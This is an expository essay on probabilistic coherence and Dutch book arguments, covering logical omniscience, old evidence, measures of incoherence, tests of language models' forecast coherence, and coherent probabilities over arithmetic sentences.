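Philosophers call such worlds impossible worlds and disagree about what they are. Some treat them as concrete places, as real as this one, and others construct them out of facts or sentences. For the betting argument, each world can be just a row of 0s and 1s. A world where the primes run out belongs in the set, even though nobody will ever settle a bet there, because it represents a gap in Ann's reasoning, and she could not have foreseen a loss that she could avoid only by closing that gap.

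Dogramaci objects that a norm like Pettigrew's may be empty, because for any sentence, somebody might not have ruled out that it is false. Pettigrew replies that this shows only that there is no sentence of which *everyone* must be certain. He has himself proved many times that "if *p*, then *q*" implies "if not *q*, then not *p*", so he would be breaking the norm if some lapse left him with a credence of 0.5 in that implication.

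A related worry is that omniscience could return on a smaller scale, because a sentence might be true in all of Ann's remaining worlds without her realising it. Pettigrew says this cannot happen, since she must have ruled out every world where the sentence is false. His answer seems to overlook that she may rule out those worlds in separate steps. Suppose Ann proves on Monday that *A* implies *B*, and on Friday that "not *A*" implies *B*. Monday's proof excludes the worlds where *A* is true and *B* is false, and Friday's excludes the worlds where both are false. *B* is true in every remaining world, so Personal Probabilism requires her to be certain of it, but she may not yet have combined the two results. Lapses like this led Hacking to deny that a reasoner must make even a single use of modus ponens.

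### Learning by ruling out worlds

Personal Probabilism specifies which credences are acceptable at a given time. Pettigrew also asks how Ann should change them when she learns some logic. If she already has a credence in the sentence she learns, she can conditionalize on it. Otherwise she rules out worlds directly, and Pettigrew works out what the Dutch book argument requires in that case.

Suppose that Ann understands "and", and that her credences are 0.5 in *A*, 0.7 in *B* and 0.3 in "*A* and *B*". Only one set of weights on the four worlds gives these numbers:

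| World | Weight before the proof | Weight after the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Both true | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| Only *A* true | 0.2 | 0 |
| Only *B* true | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Neither true | 0.1 | 0.125 |

When she proves that *A* implies *B*, she drops the world where only *A* is true and divides the other weights by their total, 0.8. Her credence in *A* falls to 0.375 and her credence in *B* rises to 0.875. Pettigrew calls this rule superconditioning. He proves that if no set of weights would produce the revisions a person plans to make to her credences, she is open to a Dutch book like the one Lewis described, with bets before and after she learns.

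The rule is much looser when more worlds are open. Suppose that Ann has the same three credences but hasn't yet learned how "*A* and *B*" relates to its parts, so that all eight worlds count. Her credences also fit these weights:

- 0.5 on the world where only *B* is true
- 0.2 on a world where *A* and *B* are true but "*A* and *B*" is false
- 0.3 on a world where *A* and "*A* and *B*" are true but *B* is false

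Ann could plan to become certain that *A* is false when she learns how "and" works, since learning this eliminates the two inconsistent worlds. She could instead plan to keep her credence of 0.5 in *A*, because the weights in the table also fit her credences. The Dutch book argument doesn't rule out either plan.

### Mercury and the problem of old evidence

When Ann proved that *A* implies *B*, she became less confident of *A*. This is bound to happen if all she does is drop worlds where *A* is true. But scientists often become *more* confident of a theory when they discover what it implies.

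The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun moves slightly with each orbit, by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein argued that his new theory of gravitation was supported by its ability to explain this extra movement, which astronomers had known about for over half a century. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that conditionalization cannot account for this argument. Let *T* be Einstein's theory and *E* the movement of Mercury's orbit. Everyone was already certain of *E*, so P(*T*|*E*) was the same as P(*T*), and on this account *E* gave no support to *T*.

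Garber argues in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* that what Einstein learned was a logical fact, that *T* entails *E*. Einstein would have learned nothing new if he had designed the theory to produce the right orbit and known from the start that it did. A logically omniscient physicist could never make such a discovery.

Dropping worlds does not solve the problem by itself. If Einstein learned that *T* entails *E*, he would drop the worlds where *T* is true and *E* is false. But he was already certain of *E*, so those worlds had probability zero and dropping them would not change his other probabilities.

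Garber's solution is to add "*T* entails *E*" to the language as a new sentence with its own credence. He compares his method to a hand-held calculator, into which a scientist enters only the sentences that matter to the problem. The method treats "*T* entails *E*" as a single block, like "it will rain", so coherence allows any credence in it. To give the new sentence some of its intended meaning, Garber adds a rule that the reasoner must give credence 0 to *T* and "*T* entails *E*" both being true while *E* is false. He proves that she can obey this rule and still be uncertain about every such entailment, except that she must give credence 0 to the claim that a tautology entails a contradiction.

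In his numerical example, the scientist is certain of *E* and has these credences:

| | "*T* entails *E*" is true | "*T* entails *E*" is false |
|---|---|---|
| *T* is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| *T* is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Her credence in *T* is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. When she learns that *T* entails *E*, it rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

The example shows that the discovery *can* support the theory, but other credences satisfy the same conditions and give the opposite result. If we replace the top row with 0.1 and 0.3 and the bottom row with 0.3 and 0.3, her credence in *T* still starts at 0.4, but the discovery lowers it to 0.25. Garber notes that the discovery raises her credence only if she thinks *T* more likely to entail *E* if *T* is true than if it is false. He could not find an illuminating general account of when she should think so.

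Richard Jeffrey tried to give conditions under which learning that *T* correctly predicts Mercury's orbit must raise a scientist's confidence in *T*. One condition was that she should not become less confident of *T* on learning only that it makes a prediction about the orbit, whether right or wrong. Eells objects that this news could reasonably lower her confidence, since the prediction might be wrong. Suppose her credence in *T* is 0.6 and she thinks *T* is as likely to entail a wrong orbit as the right one. If she learns that it entails one or the other, her credence must fall to 0.5 or less, because a wrong prediction would refute *T*. Learning that the prediction is right could still raise her credence well above 0.6.

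Eells doubts that any formula covers all cases, and Jeffrey's own example shows why. If a theory of acupuncture turned out to entail the correct value of the gravitational red shift, we should trust it less, because a theory that entails something so far from its subject is probably inconsistent and so entails everything.

### Too much and too little

Eells also thinks that Garber is wrong about which logical truths a reasoner must be certain of. Like the weakest version of the second axiom, Garber's method requires certainty about very long tautologies but not about "anything that is *F* is *F*".

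The scientist may even be allowed to doubt one entailment but required to be certain of another with the same logical structure. Suppose *T* and *E* are each long combinations of simpler sentences, and a large truth table would show that *T* entails *E*. The scientist may doubt this entailment because the calculator treats *T* and *E* as blocks. But if her language also contains sentences *A* and *B* with the same structures written out in full, she must be certain of "if *A*, then *B*".

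Garber replies to a similar worry by distinguishing truth from validity. A person can be certain that "if *A*, then *B*" is true without being certain that *A* entails *B*. This is consistent, but Eells asks how anyone would become certain of all these conditionals except by seeing that they are valid. He suggests that rational people may miss an entailment only when the reasoning behind it is complex, but he doesn't offer a measure of complexity.

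In 2004 the philosopher Haim Gaifman proposed limiting coherence to a finite set of sentences and the proofs a reasoner can carry out within it. The worlds that count are then the truth assignments to those sentences that respect those proofs. If the set contains the ten sentences about the digit, "the digit is even" and the simple links between them, Ann's credence of 0.6 in "even" is incoherent whether or not she has noticed. If the set leaves out the intermediate steps of the calculation of π, her credence of 0.1 in *D* is acceptable.

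Unlike Hacking's proposal, this does not let the reasoner set her own standard. But a larger stock can turn an acceptable credence into an unacceptable one, so we need a reason to choose one stock over another. Pettigrew would rather ask whether further reasoning is worth the effort than fix a language or a maximum proof length in advance. A logic teacher may then be at fault for doubting a law that a first-year student may reasonably doubt, because the teacher could check it with almost no effort.

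### Before there is a proof

All these proposals face a difficulty in choosing which assignments of true and false count as worlds. Almost any credences are coherent if every assignment counts, but the reasoner must again be logically omniscient if only the consistent ones do. A set in between needs its own justification, and even then it may barely constrain credence in a sentence that nobody has proved or refuted. Garrabrant and colleagues make this last objection to Hacking's approach and others that relax the rule about consequences until someone finds a proof, because these approaches don't specify what the credences should be in the meantime.

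Suppose Ann knows only that each of the first million decimal places of π has exactly one digit. Before anyone calculates the digits, she gives credence 0.91 to a 7 at every place and 0.01 to each of the other nine digits. Her ten credences for each place add up to 1, so she is coherent over the worlds she has not ruled out, which include one where every digit is a 7. But if she pays $0.91 at each place for a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7, she will spend $910,000 and get back $99,800.

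The best reply is that coherence does not tell Ann how likely rain is, either. Someone who expects almost every roll of an ordinary die to be a six can obey all the axioms, and we criticise her for ignoring the evidence about dice. If we accept that coherence leaves this matter to the evidence, it seems unfair to demand more of it for π. Eells takes a similar view of prior credences. In his account they sum up the effects of hunches, half-remembered facts and evidence of very uneven quality, and there may be no formula behind them.

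This reply shows that the repaired argument does no worse than the original at determining which credences to start with. But the original does more to connect one credence with another. If a hypothesis about the weather implies that the barometer will fall, the axioms require that Ann be no more confident of the hypothesis than of the fall. With unproved mathematics, she often doesn't know what implies what. If she suspects that *A* implies *B* but has no proof, she hasn't ruled out the worlds where *A* is true and *B* is false, so she can coherently be more confident of *A* than of *B*. Garber's method lets her assign a credence to the implication, and that credence limits her others, but the method doesn't determine what it should be.

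Pettigrew's rule about effort can give Ann a reason to look for a proof, but whether it does depends on the credences she starts with. Suppose she has a credence of 0 in *D*, for no good reason, and may buy or sell one ticket on it for 10 cents. She will sell the ticket and feel sure of keeping the money. She also feels sure that calculating the digit would not change her mind, so she sees no value in doing it, even for free.

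## Measuring how incoherent a set of beliefs is

Someone who gives credence 0.501 to both *A* and "not *A*" is open to a Dutch book, and so is someone who is certain of both. A test that checks only whether a Dutch book exists can't distinguish these two people from each other, or from almost anybody else, because nobody with opinions about enough sentences is perfectly coherent. Critics conclude that people aren't obliged to satisfy the probability axioms, because they can't. Staffel (2015), in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, answers that people can still be closer to the ideal or further from it, but this answer requires a way to measure the distance.

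To measure how incoherent a set of beliefs is, we have to divide the sure loss by the size of the bets, because a bookie can increase the loss just by raising the stakes.

### The largest guaranteed profit per dollar

Suppose a bookie can buy or sell bets on the sentences an agent has beliefs about, each at the price she considers fair, with stakes totalling at most one dollar. Her degree of incoherence is the largest profit he can guarantee himself, which is zero if she is coherent.

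We can write this as a linear program, which is a problem of making some quantity as large as possible within limits that involve only sums and fixed multiples. Let *c* be the row of her credences and *b* the row of the bookie's stakes, positive where he buys from her and negative where he sells. In world *w* his profit is *b*·(*w* − *c*). The program is:

- make *t* as large as possible
- subject to *b*·(*w* − *c*) ≥ *t* for every admitted world *w*
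- and |*b*₁| + |*b*₂| + ⋯ + |*b*ₙ| ≤ 1.

We can handle the absolute values by splitting each stake into an amount bought and an amount sold. Standard software solves such programs quickly if the list of worlds is short, but the list can be enormous when there are many sentences.

If someone has credence 0.6 in both *A* and "not *A*", the bookie should sell them bets on both. Suppose the stakes are *u* dollars on *A* and *v* dollars on "not *A*", where *u* + *v* = 1. He collects 60 cents in total and pays out *u* dollars if *A* is true and *v* dollars if it is false. His worst case is paying the larger of the two, so he should make them equal. He then pays out 50 cents either way and keeps 10. With stakes of 60 cents on *A* and 40 cents on "not *A*", he would only break even if *A* were true.

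So her degree of incoherence is 0.10. This is also the smallest adjustment that would make her coherent, measured by the largest change in any one credence. Her two credences add up to 1.2 and coherent ones add up to 1, so at least one must fall by 0.1 or more, and lowering both to 0.5 is enough. The degree of incoherence and the smallest adjustment are also equal for Ann's weather credences. The bookie made 10 cents on three $1 stakes, or 3.3 cents per dollar, and the nearest coherent credences differed from hers by 0.033 each.

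### Why the profit equals a distance

The converse theorem gives half of the explanation. Suppose that some coherent credences *p* differ from the agent's by at most *ε* for each sentence. By the theorem, the bookie can't guarantee any profit at the prices *p*. Switching to the agent's prices changes the cost of each bet by at most *ε* times its stake, and the stakes add up to at most a dollar, so he can't guarantee a profit of more than *ε* dollars.

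To show that the bookie can guarantee that much, we can consider a game between him and an opponent. The bookie chooses stakes, the opponent chooses weights for the worlds, and the bookie receives his average profit under those weights. Choosing weights amounts to choosing coherent credences *p*, so the bookie receives *b*·(*p* − *c*).

If the bookie chooses first, the opponent puts all the weight on the world that is worst for the bookie, so the most the bookie can secure is the guaranteed profit defined above. If the opponent chooses first, the bookie puts his whole dollar on the sentence where *p* and *c* differ most. He buys if the agent's price is too low and sells if it is too high, and his average profit is exactly that difference. The opponent therefore picks the *p* whose largest difference from *c* is as small as possible.

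The two amounts are equal by the minimax theorem, which implies that it doesn't matter who chooses first in games of this form. This is an instance of duality, in which a linear program for a maximum is paired with one for a minimum that has the same answer. Duality also makes a solution easy to check. The book with two 50-cent stakes shows that the answer for 0.6 and 0.6 is at least 0.10, and the coherent pair (0.5, 0.5) shows that it is at most 0.10.

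Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, gives a short proof of the same kind and credits the general result to Glauber De Bona and Marcelo Finger. In 2015 they showed that Dutch-book measures of inconsistency coincide with distance-based measures, and that linear programs can compute them.

### Other ways to count the stakes

The idea of dividing by the size of the bets goes back to Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*. They divided the loss by the money that one side or the other would have to set aside to cover the bets. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, compare this with dividing by the stakes themselves. In each case we can either add up the sizes of the separate bets or take only the largest. For credences of 0.6 and 0.6, the six combinations give:

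| Size of each bet | Loss divided by the sum of the sizes | Loss divided by the largest size |
|---|---|---|
| Its stake | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| The most the agent can lose on it | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| The most the bookie can lose on it | 0.25 | 0.50 |

They insist on sizing each bet separately. Merging the two tickets first would give a package that costs $1.20 and always pays $1, but the merging would already be part of detecting the incoherence.

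Dividing an agent's guaranteed loss by the money she must set aside to cover her bets has a natural meaning in gambling, but it gives odd results for extreme mistakes. If she pays 1 cent for a $1 ticket on a contradiction, she loses everything she could lose on that bet, so her rate of incoherence is 1. Her rate is also 1 if she pays 50 cents. Dividing by the $1 stake instead gives 0.01 and 0.50, which is closer to what most people would expect.

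Whether we divide by the sum of the stakes or by the largest stake matters when someone makes several mistakes. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in each of *A*, "not *A*", *B* and "not *B*", where *A* and *B* are unrelated. Dividing by the sum still gives 0.10, because a second losing pair doubles both the total stakes and the loss. Dividing by the largest stake gives 0.40, twice the figure for one pair. If the only limit is one dollar per stake, the bookie can bet a full dollar on every sentence at once, so his profit in dollars equals the smallest total change in credences that would restore coherence.

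When a bookie's guaranteed profit is divided by the sum of the stakes, leaving out a bet can increase the result. In an example from Schervish and colleagues, an agent pays 10, 80 and 70 cents for $1 tickets on three sentences, exactly one of which is true. A bookie who sells her all three earns 60 cents on $3 of stakes, or 0.20 per dollar. If he sells her only the last two, he earns at least 50 cents on $2, or 0.25 per dollar.

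Staffel wanted a measure of *overall* incoherence. She compared several proposals and preferred one of the Dutch book measures, along with its corresponding distance measure.

### Is it better to be nearly coherent?

De Bona and Staffel argued in 2017 that the benefits of coherence come in degrees. For example, if the agent moves from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.55 and 0.55, halfway to the nearest coherent pair, her guaranteed loss per dollar falls from 10 cents to 5. Her total squared error falls from 0.52 to 0.505 whether or not *A* is true, which is three quarters of the improvement she would get by moving to 0.5 and 0.5.

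But she is certain to become more accurate only if she changes her credences in the right direction. Credences of 0.9 in *A* and 0.1 in "not *A*" are also coherent, but if *A* is false, they are far less accurate than credences of 0.6 in both.

### Degrees of incoherence in mathematics

In 2012 Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proposed using these rates for uncertainty about mathematics. They returned to the idea in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (2019), which begins with Savage's challenge about a remote digit of π. The challenge is to explain how a theory of probability can allow people to learn just by thinking or computing.

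One existing answer loosens the requirement that anyone with credences in some sentences also have credences in all their logical combinations. Another uses I. J. Good's imaginary assistant, the "Statistician's Stooge", who withholds some of the evidence from the statistician. Seidenfeld and colleagues suggest keeping the strict standard and measuring how far people fall short of it. Ann's credence of 0.1 in *D* (the sentence that the quadrillionth digit is a 7) is then incoherent to some degree, and she can reduce the incoherence to zero by calculating the digit.

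A rate of incoherence can also guide someone who is already incoherent. Suppose Ann gives each of the ten possible digits a credence of 0.09. A bookie can buy all ten tickets at 9 cents each and collect a dollar, gaining 10 cents on the 90 he risks, or about 11 cents for each dollar at risk. The requirement of coherence doesn't determine what Ann should now charge for a ticket on "the digit is even", because no price for it will make her coherent. But a theorem of Schervish and colleagues shows that any price from 45 to 55 cents leaves her rate unchanged, while a price of 60 cents would raise it. The lower figure is the sum of her prices for the five even digits, and the upper one adds the 10 cents missing from her total.

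This works because we treated all ten digits as possible. If we allow only worlds consistent with arithmetic, just one digit is possible. Ann's degree of incoherence for *D* alone is then 0.9 if the digit is a 7 and 0.1 if it isn't. Somebody has to calculate the digit to find out which, and after that Ann no longer needs the proposal's guidance.

She might instead try to minimise the degree she *expects*. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of a 7, a credence of *x* in *D* has an expected degree of

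0.1 × (1 − *x*) + 0.9 × *x* = 0.1 + 0.8*x*,

which is smallest when *x* is 0. She should then become certain that the digit isn't a 7, although she has no evidence for this beyond the odds. The cause is familiar from the accuracy argument. For a single sentence whose truth value is the same in every world, the degree of incoherence is just the plain distance between credence and truth, and plain distance rewards false certainty.

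The strict standard also measures correctable mistakes badly. Suppose Ann gives 0.1 to each digit and 0.6 to "even". Her degree of incoherence over the arithmetical worlds is 0.9, because her credence in the true digit would have to rise from 0.1 to 1. If she notices her mistake and lowers "even" to 0.5, the degree is still 0.9. Dividing by the largest stake is no better, because the correction then lowers the figure by 0.1 if the digit is odd but raises it by 0.1 if the digit is even.

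If we admit a world for each of the ten digits, Ann's original mistake costs her 10 cents on $6 of stakes, or about 0.017 per dollar, and correcting it reduces this rate to zero. She can calculate the rate herself, but she can't use it to work out the digit, because any credence in *D* can be coherent over these worlds.

### Dutch books against language models

The difficulty disappears if the person measuring incoherence already knows how the sentences are related. Economists and computer scientists have used sentences with known relations to test language models, which will produce a probability for almost any event.

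In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models about future stock returns. They divided the possible returns for a day into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events such as "the return is in one of the middle two ranges". The relations between these events hold by construction. Each prompt listed the stock's last 60 daily returns and asked about one event. Each question was asked in a fresh session so that the model could not see its other answers. Andrews and Sarkar then solved the linear program above for each of 100 combinations of a stock and a date.

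In one set of answers, the two middle ranges had probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, which add up to 0.7833, but their combination had a probability of 0.8167. This is the same mistake Ann made about rain and snow, and it guarantees a loss of 1.1 cents per dollar of stake. The average guaranteed loss over all 100 cases ranged from 0.2 cents for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding could account for at most 0.005 cents.

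Further tests on GPT-OSS-120B suggest that its incoherence comes from a lack of coordination between separate answers. The model gave identical answers to 95% of repeated questions, so random variation explains little of the incoherence. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, the incoherence almost vanished. Irrelevant remarks could raise it tenfold. One of the worst was a user's note giving a "gut" estimate of around 70%, and even a mention of having drunk coffee that morning had a measurable effect.

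Incoherence also rose when the researchers added questions that linked two stocks or several days. Some of that increase is automatic, because extra questions can only add opportunities for the bookie. They therefore compared sets of eight questions about two stocks, varying only how closely the questions were connected. The more closely connected sets still gave the bookie about 0.1 cents more profit per dollar.

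Daniel Paleka and colleagues published a related test in 2025. According to Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, they checked selected relations between forecasts, such as those involving negation, "and" and conditional probability. Their measure is how much someone could improve a forecaster's score by changing the forecasts, with the improvement guaranteed however events turn out. For example, if a forecaster had a credence of 0.6 in both a claim and its negation, changing both to 0.5 would reduce the total squared error from 0.52 to 0.50. Paleka and colleagues found substantial violations even in models that reason at length before answering. The linear program instead covers every consequence of the axioms for the chosen events, so a set of answers that passes it would pass any other test of coherence on those events.

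In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) used questions about real events to test three models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B. They tested whether a model's probabilities stay the same when a question is reworded, whether they respect inclusion (a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that contains it), and whether the probabilities of an event and its complement add up to 1. Each test had ten scenarios. With each question in a separate chat, almost every combination of model and test produced violations in more than half the scenarios. When the questions came one after another in a single chat, Gemini broke a rule in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma in one.

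Some of the violations were large. Gemini gave 60% to Russia controlling at least 70% of Donbas at the end of October 2026, and 80% to its controlling at least 75%. A bookie could buy the first ticket from Gemini and sell it the second for a sure profit of 10 cents per dollar of stake. But Filbry and colleagues counted only whether a violation occurred, reasoning that a bookie can scale up any sure profit. A one-point gap therefore counts as much as this 20-point gap, and the violation rates don't show how serious the typical violation was.

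The related questions were also written by hand, so their logical relations are less certain to hold than those between ranges of stock returns. One question about federal courts and postal voting rules is meant to be reworded without changing its meaning, but the new version replaces "block" with "strike down". A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen's answers of 70% and 60% may be coherent. Another pair asks whether Elon Musk will be removed as head of Tesla and whether he will still hold the post, which leaves out the possibility that he resigns.

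Separate chats may not count as one believer. A bookie can profit from a disagreement between Ann and Bob, but that doesn't make them irrational. Andrews suggests giving the model a single role, such as weather forecaster, for each batch of questions and testing coherence only within that role. The stock experiment comes close to this because every session had the same instructions and data, so differences in evidence can't justify the inconsistent answers.

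### Bets before and after learning

All these measures concern probabilities for a fixed body of evidence. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to bets placed at different times, like those in Lewis's argument. The paper compares a model's present prediction with the average of the predictions it would make after new data, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each possible result.

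When Ann violated Reflection, her credence in rain was 0.5, but her planned credences, 0.6 and 0.2, averaged 0.4, so the gap *D* was 0.1. Reason and colleagues show that a bookie who must keep Ann's possible losses within her wealth can guarantee taking at most *D*/(1 + *D*) of that wealth, or about 9%.

This gap is hard to estimate from a limited number of simulated updates, so they also define an incoherence ratio, which is the square of the average shift divided by the variance of the shifts. If Ann's credence is equally likely to rise by 0.1 or fall by 0.3, the average shift is −0.1 and the variance is 0.04, so the ratio is 0.01/0.04 = 0.25. They tested models that choose which data to collect next. Some formulas for the value of new data agree when a model is coherent, but every approximate model they studied chose different data depending on which formula it used. How much this hurt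 performance depended mainly on how accurate the model was.

Filbry and colleagues tested how language models update their probabilities by comparing their answers with the correct result of conditionalization. One case began with four equally likely proteins, and a measurement should have raised the probability of one to 0.967 and lowered that of another to 0.033. Gemma 4 gave 0.643 and 0.357 when it had to answer immediately, but it gave the correct figures when it could reason first.

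### Training on Dutch books, and what coherence leaves out

Andrews proposes using the linear program as a penalty during training, since it doesn't require knowing how events turn out. Dragonevskiy tried a limited version on small language models, using template sentences with known relations and books of only two bets, either on a sentence and its negation or on the same sentence in two question formats. In the first experiment, two of the four training runs produced coherent but useless credences, which were either all 0.5 or extreme and largely unrelated to the truth. Dragonevskiy then added a penalty for squared error on sentences whose truth was known. Over ten runs, the median profit from betting on a sentence and its negation fell to 0.0015 per dollar, compared with 0.28 after ordinary training, and accuracy on new facts was about the same (85% against 83%). The error penalty alone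 had reduced the profit to 0.12, so the Dutch book penalty accounted for only part of the improvement.

The failed runs show why low incoherence does not guarantee accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a perfectly coherent forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Among their 15 models, the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91), but the differences in accuracy were small. Average squared error ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, while incoherence varied by a factor of about 100.

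Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, examines the connection between coherence and calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives a probability of, say, 70% happen 70% of the time. Suppose *A* happens on half of all occasions, and a forecaster gives *A* probability 1 whenever it is going to happen and 0 whenever it isn't, but always gives "not *A*" 0.5. All her forecasts are calibrated, yet on every occasion a bookie could guarantee himself a profit of 25 cents per dollar of stake.

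Her *average* forecasts, 0.5 and 0.5, are coherent, and Kato proves that any calibrated forecaster's average forecasts must be. So if a model's average answers are incoherent, we know it is miscalibrated without waiting for any outcomes. Using this and more sensitive tests, Kato established a minimum amount of miscalibration above zero in all seven main comparisons, which covered four predictors and two data sets. A minimum of zero would not have shown that a predictor was calibrated.

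## Probabilities over sentences that become coherent in the limit

No program can compute coherent credences for all the sentences of arithmetic, but a program might get closer to coherence the longer it runs. Suppose it takes a day *n* and a sentence *A* and prints a credence, P*ₙ*(*A*). The program is coherent in the limit if its credence in each sentence approaches a limit as *n* grows and these limits are coherent, even if its credences are incoherent on every day.

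### What the limit would look like

Haim Gaifman formalized this kind of coherence in 1964. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, state the conditions as follows. An assignment P of numbers from 0 to 1 is coherent relative to a theory if:

1. P(*A*) = 1 whenever the theory proves *A*.
2. P(*A* ∨ *B*) = P(*A*) + P(*B*) whenever the theory proves that *A* and *B* are not both true.

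Gaifman showed that any such assignment amounts to a probability distribution over the theory's completions, which are the worlds consistent with the theory. A completion is a consistent extension of the theory that contains either *A* or "not *A*" for every sentence *A*.

To see why, we can list all the sentences and draw a tree. The trunk splits into a branch where the first sentence is true and one where it is false, each of these splits on the second sentence, and so on. We weight each branch by the credence that everything along it is true. The second condition ensures that the weights of the two branches at each split add up to the weight of the branch they grew from. The first ensures that a branch that contradicts the theory has weight 0. An endless path that avoids all such branches is a completion, because a proof of a contradiction uses only finitely many sentences, so some finite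 stretch of the path would already contradict the theory. P(*A*) is the chance that *A* is true on a path chosen at random according to the weights.

Let *C* be the sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent". It is independent of Peano arithmetic, so some paths make it true and others make it false. A credence of 0.7 in *C* is therefore coherent. A coherent assignment describes a reasoner who has finished thinking and is uncertain only about independent sentences.

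### What a program can approach

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) ask in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* how close a program can get. They start from two demands that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made of any theory of inductive reasoning. Its language should be rich enough for science, and its probabilities should be accessible to us, ideally by computation.

They prove that no program can approximate a coherent assignment for Peano arithmetic to a known accuracy. Such a program would let us follow a path up the tree. At each fork, we would calculate the weights of both branches more and more accurately until one was clearly above 0, then take that branch. The path would be a completion of Peano arithmetic that a program could list, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out. A program that gives only rising lower bounds on each credence would not avoid this problem, because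 a lower bound on the credence in "not *A*" gives an upper bound on the credence in *A*.

The task becomes possible if we don't need to know how accurate the approximations are. The program goes through the list of sentences and accepts each one unless it contradicts the axioms and the earlier verdicts. On day *n*, it spends only *n* steps looking for each contradiction, so it will make mistakes. But it can change its verdict on the first sentence only once, from acceptance to rejection. After that, it can change its verdict on the second at most once more, and so on down the list. Each verdict eventually settles, and the settled verdicts together form a completion.

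This gives every sentence a limiting credence of 0 or 1. To get a limit of 0.7 for *C*, we can run the program twice, once with *C* as an extra axiom and once with "not *C*", and average the results with weights 0.7 and 0.3.

Mercier and colleagues are not satisfied with this kind of assignment. The program may revise its verdicts on the first *k* sentences up to 2*ᵏ* − 1 times, and nobody can tell whether the last revision has already happened. In their words, "a miss here is as good as a mile". Statisticians also rely on long-run results, but they often know how fast their errors shrink.

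### Building a theory from random sentences

Abram Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), describes a more interesting assignment. It comes from the following random process:

1. Draw a sentence at random, by a method that can produce any sentence but favours short ones. In Hahn's summary of the process, each extra symbol halves the chance.
2. Keep the sentence if it is consistent with the sentences kept so far. Otherwise discard it.
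3. Repeat forever.

P(*A*) is the probability that the process eventually keeps *A*. To apply this to arithmetic, we start with Peano's axioms already in the collection.

The result is coherent. A provable sentence never contradicts the collection, so the process keeps it when it eventually comes up. For any other sentence, either it or its negation becomes impossible first, and the process keeps the other.

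Suppose there are only four sentences to draw, *A*, "not *A*", *B* and "not *B*", each with probability 1/4, and that *B* implies *A*. The first draw has these effects:

| First sentence drawn | Chance that *A* is kept | Chance that *B* is kept |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | 1 | 1/2 |
| not *A* | 0 | 0 |
| *B* | 1 | 1 |
| not *B* | 1/2 | 0 |
| Average | 5/8 | 3/8 |

Without the implication, both averages would be 1/2. The consistency check alone has made *A* more probable than *B*.

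No program can carry out the second step perfectly, since it would have to recognise every contradiction. Demski's program instead generates many random collections and spends longer looking for contradictions each time. To estimate P(*A*), it adds sentences to each collection until it adds *A* or "not *A*", then reports the fraction of collections that ended with *A*. Early collections may have undetected inconsistencies, but these become rarer as the search time grows. Demski proves that the fraction converges to P(*A*).

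His assignment is also non-dogmatic: it gives credence 1 only to provable sentences and credence 0 only to refutable ones. Any sentence that the axioms do not refute could be the first one drawn, so it has positive probability. If the axioms do not prove a sentence, its negation also has positive probability, so the sentence itself has probability below 1.

### Learning from instances

The sentence *C* says that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction from Peano's axioms. It is a Π₁ sentence, meaning it says that every number has some property that a computer can check for each number separately. Peano arithmetic proves every instance of *C*, so Demski's limiting credence in each instance is 1. But his credence in *C* itself stays below 1, because "not *C*" might have been drawn first.

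Gaifman inductivity also requires that a reasoner's confidence in a Π₁ sentence tend to 1 as she confirms more and more of its instances, and eventually all of them.

Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, work out when this kind of learning is possible. Let *U* be a universal claim and *Eₙ* the claim that its first *n* instances are true. Since *U* implies *Eₙ*,

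P(*U*|*Eₙ*) = P(*U*) / P(*Eₙ*).

This tends to 1 exactly when P(*U*) is positive and P(*Eₙ*) falls all the way to P(*U*).

Either condition can fail. Let *U* be "all ravens are black", and suppose we treat the colour of each raven as a separate coin toss. P(*Eₙ*) is then 1/2*ⁿ*, so P(*U*) must be 0. After a million black ravens, we would still give the next one a 50% chance of being black and be certain that some raven isn't. The second condition fails for *C*. If P(*C*) is 0.7, it stays at 0.7 however many instances we check, because their probability was already 1.

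The second condition, applied to every universal claim, is called the Gaifman condition. It conflicts with non-dogmatism as defined above, because it requires credence 1 in *C*, which Peano arithmetic does not prove. Hutter and colleagues therefore weaken non-dogmatism to require positive credence only in sentences true in some "separating" model, roughly an interpretation where every false generalization fails for something the language can name. "Not *C*" has no such model, because no number we can name encodes a proof of a contradiction.

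They then show that one assignment can meet both requirements. They list the sentences that have separating models, choose one such model for each, and give the *i*th chosen model a weight of 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), so the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. The weights add up to 1, and the credence in a sentence is the total weight of the models where it is true. This proves that the assignment exists but doesn't give a way to compute it, because no procedure can decide which sentences belong on the list.

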